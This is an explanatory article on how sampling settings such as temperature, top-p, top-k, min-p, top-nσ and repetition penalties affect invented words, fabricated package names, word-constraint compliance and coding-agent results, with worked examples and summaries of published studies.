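# How temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalties affect invented words and rule-following in language models

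## How does a language model pick its next word, and what do the settings change?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a score for every piece that could come next, based on the text so far, and a short routine called the sampler uses those scores to pick one. Sampling settings are the numbers that control this routine, including temperature (the best known), top-k, top-p and the repetition penalty. People who run a model on their own machine can change all of them, and commercial services often expose a few. The settings change only how the sampler chooses from the scores, not the model itself. They can make a text dull or lively, and they may also affect whether the model makes up words and facts, whether it follows an instruction about vocabulary, and how long it reasons before it answers.

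Language models build text from pieces called tokens. A common word is often a single token, including the space in front of it, while a rare word takes several. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens to choose from. Any token can follow any other, so a model can invent words by joining tokens into strings that nobody has used before.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020), which introduced top-p, expresses the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Each new token joins the context for the next one. Ordinary sampling never goes back to replace a bad token, so one odd token changes the scores at every later step.

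### From scores to probabilities

The raw score of a token is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the formula is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

In this made-up example, the text so far is "At the pond the children fed the", and only four tokens can follow: "ducks" with a logit of 5, "geese" with 4, "swans" with 2, and "um", a word fragment that doesn't fit, with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 148.4, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 211.4. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities in the middle column.

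| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ducks | 5 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| geese | 4 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| swans | 2 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.12 |
| um | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

A token's probability depends only on the gaps between logits. The odds of one token against another are exp(gap / T), so the odds of "ducks" against "um" are 148 to 1 at temperature 1, 12 to 1 at temperature 2, and about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.5. Temperature therefore has the largest effect on tokens with logits furthest below the highest, but it never changes the order of the tokens.

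As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the top token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and in the example it gives "ducks" every time. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so engines (the programs that run models) use greedy decoding when the temperature is set to zero. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence, because a less probable first word can lead to a very probable continuation. Finding that sentence exactly would mean searching all continuations, which would take far too much computation.

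### Cutting off the tail

At any step, most tokens in a model's vocabulary would be wrong choices. Each has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, and Holtzman and colleagues blame this "unreliable tail" for the incoherent text that results when a sampler draws from the full distribution. Truncation discards unlikely tokens before the draw, leaving a candidate set. The sampler then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

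Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. In the example, k = 2 keeps "ducks" and "geese" at any temperature, because temperature does not change the tokens' ranking.

Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the probabilities of "ducks" and "geese" add up to 0.96, so the set contains those two tokens. At temperature 2 they add up to only 0.84, so the set also includes "swans".

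Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a threshold, which *Control the Temperature* (2025) gives as p × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely token. With p = 0.1, the threshold is 0.07 at temperature 1, which drops "swans", and 0.052 at temperature 2, which keeps it. In terms of logits, min-p keeps the tokens within T × ln(1/p) of the highest logit, so this range widens in proportion to the temperature, T.

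Top-nσ works directly on the logits and keeps the tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest logit. The four logits have a standard deviation of 1.92, so with n = 1 the cutoff is 3.08, which again keeps only "ducks" and "geese". A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ still keeps the same tokens.

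All four rules happen to agree at temperature 1 because of the particular numbers used here. Holtzman and colleagues criticize top-k because no single value of k suits both of two common situations. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, but top-k with k = 50 still admits 49 others. After "She picked up the", hundreds of nouns would be reasonable, and a small k excludes most of them. Top-p and min-p were designed to keep fewer tokens in the first case and more in the second. The drawback is that they also keep more tokens when someone raises the temperature, because this flattens the distribution just as uncertainty does.

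### Penalties for repeating

Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The repetition penalty θ does it by scaling. As Modular's *apply penalties to logits* describes the operation, the engine divides a positive logit by θ and multiplies any other logit by θ:

z → z / θ if z > 0, and z → z × θ otherwise

The repetition penalty divides positive logits by θ but multiplies negative ones by it, because dividing a negative logit would raise it. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation of a widely used open-source library, the penalty applies at most once per token, however often it has occurred, and the paper that introduced the penalty suggested a value of about 1.2. If "ducks" has appeared before, θ = 1.2 lowers its logit from 5 to 4.17 and its probability from 0.70 to 0.51.

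Because the penalty scales logits, adding the same number to every logit changes the penalty's effect, even though it leaves the original softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose the four logits were 15, 14, 12 and 10. The probabilities would still be 0.70, 0.26, 0.035 and 0.005, but θ = 1.2 would now lower the logit for "ducks" from 15 to 12.5, below "geese" at 14, and its probability would drop from 0.70 to 0.16. So a penalty of 1.2 can be mild in one model and severe in another, and a value tuned for one model may not suit another.

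Frequency and presence penalties subtract instead. OpenAI's formula, which Eye AI's *Parameter details* reproduces, amounts to:

zⱼ → zⱼ − cⱼ × α_frequency − [cⱼ > 0] × α_presence

Here cⱼ is the number of times token j has already appeared, and the bracket equals 1 if cⱼ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty lowers a token's logit by a fixed amount once it has appeared, while the frequency penalty lowers it further with every use. If "ducks" has appeared three times and both coefficients are 0.5, its logit falls from 5 to 5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. "Geese" then leads with a probability of 0.66, and "ducks" has 0.24. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the effect of these penalties, but the frequency penalty has no upper limit and can keep growing as the text gets longer. Engines also differ in which text they count. The repetition penalty usually covers the prompt as well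 as the output.

### The order of operations

Two engines with identical settings can produce different candidate sets if they apply temperature and truncation in different orders. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation by default, while llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on personal computers, does the reverse.

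With top-p 0.9 and temperature 2, applying temperature first keeps three tokens and gives "ducks" a probability of 0.55, "geese" 0.33 and "swans" 0.12. Applying top-p first selects tokens using the original probabilities and keeps only two. Temperature then flattens their probabilities to 0.62 for "ducks" and 0.38 for "geese", so "swans" cannot appear. This example has only four tokens, but over a full vocabulary Roush and colleagues measured a very large difference between the two orders.

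The position of the penalties matters too. llama.cpp applies them first, while mistral.rs, another engine, applies them last, after temperature and truncation, according to its *Sampling parameters* documentation. In the example above, the additive penalties lowered the logit of "ducks" to 3. With top-p 0.9 at temperature 1, if the penalties come first, the two leading tokens have a combined probability of 0.899, just short of the threshold, so "swans" also stays in the candidate set. If they come last, top-p has already narrowed the set to "ducks" and "geese", and the penalties can only move probability between those two.

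### What happens when nobody touches the settings

Default settings vary between programs. The values below come from the official parameter reference for vLLM (an engine common on servers), the manual page for Debian's *llama-server* (the server program of llama.cpp), and Hugging Face's *Generation*.

| Setting | vLLM | llama.cpp server | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0, if sampling is on |
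| Top-k | off | 40 | 50, if sampling is on |
| Top-p | 1.0 (off) | 0.95 | 1.0 (off) |
| Min-p | off | 0.05 | off unless given |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 (off) | 1.00 (off) | off unless given |

Hugging Face's library decodes greedily unless the user turns sampling on, and temperature has no effect until then. A model can also ship with a configuration file that sets its own values. Modular's engine, for example, uses the user's values first, then the model's file, then its own defaults, according to *SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults*.

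In July 2026, the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic defaulted to a temperature of 1.0, the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct set 0.6, and Mistral suggested 0.15 for its instruction-following models (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*).

In the pond example, these differences determine whether nonsense is possible. Under vLLM's defaults, the sampler draws from the full distribution, and "um" comes up about once in 211 draws. Under llama.cpp's defaults, "um" never comes up because top-p 0.95 removes it before the draw. An experiment that reports only "temperature 1" therefore leaves out settings that can change the output. La Rosa named the active samplers and their order in every request, which kept the engine's other defaults from taking effect unnoticed.

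### Invented words and rules about words

A fabrication is output that looks plausible but names or asserts something that does not exist or has no support. The narrowest kind is the nonword, a word-like string that appears in no dictionary and that nobody uses. Holtzman and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which wrote a wildlife report about a "white-bat and umidauda migration" across Australia. Other fabrications look more plausible, such as the "Professor Chuperas Omwell" who talks to Sky News in another of their samples, drawn from the full distribution with no truncation. A fabrication can also consist entirely of ordinary words, as in "Ducks have four legs". A spell-checker would catch "umidauda" but not the claim about ducks, so a count of nonwords is a poor measure of the rate of false statements.

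A word constraint is a rule about which words an output must include or avoid, such as "Describe the pond in a sentence that includes the word *swans*" or "Describe the pond without the word *ducks*." Compliance is the share of outputs that satisfy the whole constraint, so an output with four of five required words counts as a failure.

Sampling an unlikely word can satisfy a rule or break one, depending on whether the word is required or forbidden. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5% at each of 200 steps and the steps are independent, which they are not in real text. The word then appears at least once in about 63% of outputs, which comply if the word is required and break the rule if it is forbidden. A truncation setting that removes the word from every candidate set prevents any violation of the forbidden-word rule but makes the required-word rule impossible to satisfy. If the removed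 token is instead the start of a nonword, the removal is purely beneficial. The sampler treats all these cases alike because it uses only the token's low score.

Temperature behaves similarly. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 in the pond example nearly eliminates the unwanted "um", but it also cuts the probability of "swans" from 0.035 to 0.002, which is a problem if the user asked for swans. It raises "ducks" from 0.70 to 0.88, which is a bigger problem if the user banned ducks. These figures assume that the instruction had no effect on the logits. In a capable model, the ban has usually changed them already. If "ducks" is at the bottom of the ranking with a logit of 0, the same drop in temperature makes the model almost certain to comply. Lowering the temperature strengthens whatever ranking the model has produced, so its effect on rule-following depends on whether that ranking already reflects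 the rule. For factual questions, a low temperature likewise favours the top-ranked answer, whether or not it is true.

A repetition penalty discourages loops, but it penalizes every token that has already occurred, including ones the text needs. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that when the penalty is too high, the sampler can no longer use spaces or full stops, and the text becomes incoherent. The penalty would also work against a required word that has to appear several times, though this is an inference from the formula.

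Token blocking sets a token's logit to minus infinity, so the sampler cannot draw it. Blocking "ducks" enforces the ban at that step and spreads the word's 70% probability across the other tokens. Each becomes about 3.4 times as likely, and "um" goes from 0.5% to 1.6%. Hugging Face's documentation has a real example that uses a strong penalty instead of an outright block. A small Qwen model, decoding greedily, completes "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "John Trump Sr." Subtracting 10 from the logit of "Trump" changes nothing, because the model uses a different token, the one with a space in front. When 10 is subtracted from that token's logit instead, the model writes "Donald John Harper", although nothing in the prompt supports the surname "Harper".

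## Why do models invent words and names, and does a low temperature stop it?

A rare word takes several draws, one for each of its tokens, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose a model needs the tokens "ocean" and "ic" to write "oceanic". After the sampler draws "ocean", "ic" has a probability of 0.97 and "s" has 0.01, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. If the sampler draws "s", the text ends in "oceans". That is a real word, but the sentence still needs an adjective, and "ic" is a common adjective ending. If the sampler then draws "ic", the result is "oceansic".

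Those probabilities are made up, but GPT-2 did write "oceansic" and "efforteless", according to *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021). A single unlikely token after a valid beginning is enough to produce a nonword like these, which looks like English because nearly all of its tokens were sensible choices.

A small risk at each token adds up over a whole text. If every token independently has a 0.1% chance of being a bad piece, a 500-token text has about a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and a 2,000-token text has about an 86% chance. In real text the draws are not independent, since one bad piece makes another more likely, so the errors would probably cluster in fewer texts.

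Temperature has a dramatic effect on this kind of error. Imagine a step with one right token and 10,000 wrong ones, each with a ten-millionth of the right token's probability. Together the wrong tokens have about 0.1% at temperature 1. Dividing the logits by T raises each of those tiny ratios to the power 1/T, which gives the following:

| Temperature | Chance of a bad piece per token | Chance of at least one in 500 tokens |
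|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1.2 | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 18% | nearly 100% |

The table is for sampling without truncation, which would remove most of these tokens unless a high temperature brought them back into the candidate set. But not every fabrication comes from the tail of the distribution. If they all did, a temperature of 0.7 would nearly eliminate them.

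### Errors that the model rates as likely

Many fabrications consist of probable tokens rather than unlikely ones from the tail. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several language models and checked their answers for nonexistent software packages (bundles of ready-made code). One name that recurred was "huggingface-cli", where the correct name is "huggingface[cli]". The false name is a probable one, and a programmer might well guess it too.

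Suppose a model gives a false name a probability of 60% and the real one 40%, treating each name as a single choice for simplicity. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds in favor of the false name, from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, so it now appears 69% of the time. Under greedy decoding it appears every time. If the real name had the 60% instead, the same change would cut the error rate from 40% to 31%, and greedy decoding would eliminate the error. Over a mixed set of questions, the gains and losses partly cancel, so the average error rate may hardly change even though each answer becomes more predictable. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that a lower temperature can't fix associations that are missing, outdated or wrong in the model's parameters.

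Asking the same question repeatedly helps to separate the two kinds of error. If a false name has probability q in each answer, it appears in all of ten repeats with probability q¹⁰ and in none of them with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. A name with q = 0.01 is absent from all ten about 90% of the time, and a name with q = 0.98 appears in all ten about 82% of the time. So a name that never recurs was probably an accident of sampling, while one that always recurs is the name the model ranks highest.

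For answers in whole sentences, the wording changes even when the meaning doesn't. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes a method by Farquhar and colleagues that groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the answers are guesses. Entropy can't detect a consistent error, because the same false answer given ten times has an entropy of 0, just as the same correct answer does.

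*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested whether a higher temperature would expose such cases by producing more varied answers, using five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions had all their answers in a single group, but the detectors did not get consistently better at separating true answers from false ones. Some of the extra variety was unrelated to fabrication, and the best temperature depended on the dataset.

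### Invented software packages

Package names are the best-measured case of fabrication, because public registries list every package that exists and a program can check a name against them. Invented package names are also a security risk, because anyone can register one, fill the package with malicious code, and wait for programmers to install it at a model's suggestion. Lanyado registered one such name, "huggingface-cli", with harmless contents, and the package received 30,000 downloads in three months.

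*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names in those samples, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for open models.

Spracklen and colleagues then varied the temperature for four of the models as they generated Python code. The OpenAI models fabricated only slightly more names at temperature 1 than at 0. Between 1 and 2 the rate rose sharply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models could go up to temperature 5, and at the highest settings they produced more false names than real ones. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if both kinds of error were present, with confident errors remaining at temperature 0 and errors from sampling unlikely tokens dominating above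 1.

The repetition test supports the same conclusion. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. Of the false names, 43% came back in all ten runs, 39% in none, and the other 18% in some. They also tried tighter truncation to keep improbable tokens out of the names, with top-p as low as 0.4, top-k as low as 5 and min-p as high as 0.3, but the fabrication rate rose slightly.

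The 39% of invented package names that never recurred were not necessarily tail errors, though. A model that knows no suitable package may spread its probability thinly over hundreds of plausible names. None of them would be likely to recur under sampling, but greedy decoding would produce the same one each time. In that situation, a low temperature makes the model repeat one invented name, which is, if anything, more useful to an attacker. This follows from how greedy decoding works, but Spracklen and colleagues did not test it directly.

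Later comparisons show how much the effect depends on the model. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, using either sampling at temperature 1 and top-k 50 or greedy decoding. On average, 29.7% of the names were false with sampling and 25.6% with greedy decoding. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the published figures are the same for both settings in all four languages. Sampling would be very unlikely to produce that result, so those rows are probably an error. The table averages the four languages for the other six models.

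| Model | False names, temperature 1 | False names, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 39% | 52% |

Greedy decoding halved the rate of invented package names for one model and raised it by a third for another. Some of the improvement could come from shorter lists rather than better choices of name. In Python, the eight models together listed about 80,000 names with sampling and 48,000 with greedy decoding. Djire and colleagues observed that, under sampling, prompts that produced longer lists tended to have a higher share of false names. A model that stops after a few well-known packages has fewer chances to invent one. A user who needs a long list might therefore not see the same improvement.

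Rust appears to be the exception to the rise at high temperatures. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found that temperature had no significant effect on how often models gave false names for Rust packages, called crates. The rates for four models stayed between 16.2% and 26.1%. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% as the temperature rose from 0 to 5.

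This result calls for caution. At temperature 5, sampling from the full distribution should give gibberish, so something was probably excluding unlikely tokens. The models ran with their default configurations, and if the engine truncated before applying the temperature, as llama.cpp does, even a temperature of 5 could only change the odds among tokens that were already likely. The count is also doubtful. Zheng and colleagues report that 45% of the "false crates" were real parts of Rust's standard library that the code referred to incorrectly, such as "thread" and "duration". Others in their top ten, including "trefcell", "tu32" and "thashset", look like real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, which suggests a fault in the program that extracted them. None of the ten most frequent names is clearly an invention. If the measure consists largely of such cases, a change in true fabrication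 could easily go unnoticed.

Misclassification has inflated other counts too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the Spracklen experiment on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its first versions reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. In November 2026, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and removed from the count correct import statements whose module name differs from the package name. The rates fell by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0%, which is about as low as those of the best 2024 models. After the correction, DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, was no longer an outlier.

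Churilov used the default settings and did not vary the temperature, but all five models invented the same 104 names. If each model had produced these names by randomly sampling unlikely tokens, the five would almost never have agreed on one. Churilov suggests two explanations, both more likely than chance. Several companies' models may have learned from documentation that calls a package by an informal name, or the models may extend naming patterns too far. Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from a real package.

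Some fabrications combine a real beginning with an invented ending, as "oceansic" does. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined packages for the language Go, which programmers identify by web address. The models usually gave a real host, most often GitHub, and then made up the repository. More than half of the GitHub addresses were false. The host is easy to predict, but getting the repository name right requires specific knowledge.

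### Words that appear in no dictionary

Ordinary words have no registry, so researchers check them against a dictionary or a large word list. *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (2024) defines a "non-existing words ratio" as the percentage of words in a model's output that are missing from such a list. The Ukrainian list has 2.6 million distinct words from a corpus of fiction. The Arabic list has 3.9 million and draws on several sources, because a list of standard Arabic alone would reject real dialect words. The ratio depends heavily on the list, since a rare surname missing from it counts as a nonword and a misprint included in it counts as a real word.

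Formatting errors can also dominate a count of invented words. Among the novel words in GPT-2's output, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* classes 754 as typographical errors, but 706 of these were errors in spacing or punctuation and only 48 were misspellings. Another 838 strings had no recognizable structure, of which 658 were random characters and 180 were pronounceable inventions such as "Aumulule". A program that counted every string missing from a dictionary would have counted mostly run-together words and random characters.

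Word puzzles avoid much of this, because each answer is a single word. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave models 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make as many words as possible from seven letters. GPT-5-mini's best configuration had 11% of its answers rejected, but 65% of the model's rejected answers were real English words that the newspaper's editors had left out. This implies that about 4% of its answers were nonwords. Qwen3 32B, the best of the open models, had 20% rejected, and only 13% of the Qwen family's rejected answers were real words, which implies up to 18% nonwords. These are rough upper estimates, because they combine one configuration's rejection rate with a share for the whole family, and some rejected answers may have broken another rule of the game.

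The puzzle results don't show how temperature affected the words. Tuck and Verma ran Qwen at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, as its developers recommend, with a repetition penalty of 1.2 that could also have affected the words. They left GPT-5-mini at its default settings.

Models seem to invent more words in languages with less training data. *Strategic Insights in Human and Large Language Model Tactics* (2024) describes a word-guessing game in which models rarely guessed invalid words in English, but in Latvian such guesses were one of the main problems. *CWoMP* (2026) reports how often GlossLM, a model that labels the meaningful parts of words in little-documented languages, produced labels that were not in its training vocabulary. The rate was 0.4% for Nyangbo, 4.0% for Uspanteko and 7.1% for Lezgi, but 45% for Gitksan, which had very few training sentences. Because the labels were checked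 against the training vocabulary and not a dictionary, a correct but new label would count as invented. Still, the hundredfold range between languages suggests that what a model has learned strongly affects how often it invents words.

None of these studies compared nonword counts across temperatures. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three models 490 cue words, such as "beach", and asked for the first words that came to mind, 100 times per cue at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied and less like people's typical answers. However, the researchers corrected spellings before the analysis, which would have erased many of the nonwords. The expectation that a lower temperature means fewer nonwords therefore rests only on the package studies and on the fact that lowering the temperature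 makes unlikely tokens less probable.

### Temperature and factual accuracy

A temperature of zero is often recommended for factual work, and some experiments appear to support this. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, for every model and dataset tested. Small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. But the test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so accuracy started near its maximum and could only fall. It left out questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong and a higher temperature would sometimes produce the right one. The experiment therefore shows that raising the temperature can make a model get answers wrong that it would otherwise get right, but not whether lowering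 it reduces errors overall.

Open-ended descriptions also become less factual at higher temperatures. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and factual consistency fell as the temperature rose. When the descriptions were used as input for a prediction task, accuracy differed by less than 3% across the settings and did not consistently rise or fall with temperature.

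An older experiment on fiction also found weak effects. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 write stories at temperatures from almost 0 to 2, with top-k 50. At higher temperatures, the stories tended to be slightly more novel and moderately less coherent. Stories have no facts to get wrong, so these results are little evidence about accuracy, but they weaken the idea that temperature simply trades accuracy for creativity.

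In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), when GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents without safeguards, the average number of detected errors per output was lower at temperature 1 (1.80) than at temperature 0 (2.48). The standard deviation was larger than the average at every setting, so the difference is probably noise.

Roig (2026) ran the broadest test in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, using 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig generated the documents from a database, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were traps about people or things that weren't in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

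Roig compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but the lowest fabrication rate in only 47%. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest fabrication rate in about 25% of cases by chance, so it is a better choice than a setting picked at random, though far from guaranteed to be the best. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for the majority of models, but this is too strong because the other 53% combines the results for three temperatures.

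The differences were also small in most cases. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. For comparison, one Qwen3 model's fabrication rate differed by 2.4 points between two servers of the same type, both at temperature 0. The choice of model mattered far more. Even at its best temperature, Llama 3.1 70B fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions, compared with 1.2% for GLM 4.5. Document length could matter just as much. GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature tested was 7% with 32,000 tokens of documents and about 70% with 200,000.

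## Do top-p and top-k keep nonsense out when the temperature rises?

Top-p and top-k mostly keep nonsense out at temperature 1 or below. Above that, top-p can let in nearly the whole vocabulary. Top-k still excludes most tokens, but the poor ones it keeps become much more likely. Some newer sampling rules work far better at high temperatures. The temperature at which nonsense starts to appear depends on the model, and for several small open models it is between 1.0 and 1.3.

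Training favors leaving a little probability on every word, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of a word that does occur approaches zero. Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describes this as hedging. Truncation is meant to remove that extra probability before a token is drawn. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it is a possible continuation. A high temperature undermines this approach because it raises the probabilities of unlikely tokens without making them better continuations.

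### How temperature changes the candidate set

The earlier example of one right token and many wrong ones shows how top-p fails. Suppose the number of wrong tokens is 100,000, which is closer to a real vocabulary, and each again has a ten-millionth of the right token's probability. At temperature 1, the right token has 99% of the probability, so top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token. At temperature 2, each wrong token has about 1/3,162 of the right token's probability, and together they outweigh it by about 32 to 1. The right token's share falls to 3%, so top-p also keeps about 89,700 wrong tokens to reach 90%.

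| Temperature | Size of the top-p 0.9 set | Chance of a wrong token, top-p 0.9 | Chance of a wrong token, top-k 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0005% |
| 1.2 | 21,900 | 3% | 0.007% |
| 1.5 | 85,400 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 89,700 | 97% | 1.5% |

The set contains only the right token until that token's probability falls below 90%, at a temperature of about 1.18. Thousands of other tokens then enter almost at once. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) describes a similar turning point in a toy model with "proper" and "improper" tokens. Beyond it, the share of improper tokens rises quickly.

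Top-p can also cut too many words when a model is confident. Hewitt found that at top-p 0.95, GPT-2 Large can only continue a text that begins with "Donald" with "Trump". After "My name", it can only continue with "is", although "was" would also be reasonable.

Top-k doesn't let in more tokens as the temperature rises. In the example it keeps the same 50 at every temperature, but 49 of them are wrong. These are rarely chosen at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 the chance of picking one is 1.5% per token, which makes at least one error in a 500-token text almost certain. Top-k usually does worse than this on real text, because the tokens ranked second to fiftieth tend to be far more probable than the average token in the tail.

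Top-nσ also keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but the number varies from step to step. With M for the highest logit and σ for the standard deviation of all the logits, it keeps token i if zᵢ ≥ M − nσ. Dividing every logit by T also divides M and σ by T, so the test becomes:

zᵢ / T ≥ M / T − nσ / T, which is the same as zᵢ ≥ M − nσ

*Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the top-nσ rule and proves that the temperature cancels out of it. The paper also explains why a cut at one standard deviation (n = 1) is strict. In Llama-3-8B, most logits form a bell curve of irrelevant tokens, and the highest logit is about ten standard deviations above the average. With n = 1, the rule keeps only tokens whose logits fall within the top tenth of that distance.

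Top-nσ keeps the same set of tokens at every temperature, but that set can still include bad ones. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that σ depends mostly on the tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens and is a poor guide to the few at the top. They report that even n = 1 admitted some irrelevant tokens after "The capital of France is". Their own rule, min-k, cuts the sorted logits at a steep drop near the top, so its choice of tokens doesn't depend on temperature either. In 200 comparisons, human raters preferred min-k's text 75 times and top-nσ's 67 times, with 58 ties, so the two may be about equally good.

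### What happens to coding agents and long texts

Roush and colleagues tested these rules on 29 open models with 1 to 122 billion parameters and logged how many tokens each rule kept at every step. They also tested two newer rules, p-less and top-H. P-less keeps each token whose probability is at least the probability that two independent draws would match. Top-H adds tokens until the entropy of the set reaches a fixed share of the entropy of the whole distribution. They applied all the rules after temperature, which is the default order in most engines.

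Some of the clearest results came from coding agents, models that fix software by issuing a long series of commands. The tasks were real GitHub issues, and a fix counted only if it passed the project's own tests. The set sizes in the table are medians from stories by ten models. The last three columns come from a separate experiment and show how many of 100 issues an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B resolved.

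| Rule | Median set, T = 1 | Median set, T = 2 | Resolved, T = 1 | Resolved, T = 1.5 | Resolved, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 89,581 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-k 50 | 51 | 51 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 54 | 33 | 25 | 0 |
| P-less | 1 | 21 | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

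At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule made no significant difference. At temperature 2, the agents using top-p, top-k or Top-H resolved no tasks because they issued broken commands. One stray character or missing quotation mark is enough to make a command unreadable. Across three Qwen3.5 models at temperature 1.5, top-k agents issued 15 malformed commands per attempt and top-p agents 6.6, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ.

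The result held when Roush and colleagues drew 100 new issues. At temperature 2, top-nσ agents resolved 46, 62 and 53 of them with the three models, and top-p agents resolved none. Across all six comparisons at that temperature, there were 277 issues that only the top-nσ agent resolved and none that only the top-p agent resolved.

The 9B model's rise from 36 to 51 with top-nσ did not recur on the new issues, where it resolved 46 at both temperatures, so the table does not establish that a high temperature improves an agent when the truncation is good. Part of top-nσ's stability comes from leaving only one token on about half of all steps, where temperature can have no effect.

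Long texts showed the same split. On a benchmark that asks for at least 2,000 words, Roush and colleagues counted an output as healthy if it did not end in a loop and another language model judged every sampled passage coherent. At temperature 1, 90% to 93% of outputs were healthy under every truncation rule. At temperature 2, 93% were healthy under top-nσ, 69% under min-p, 15% under top-k and 1% under top-p.

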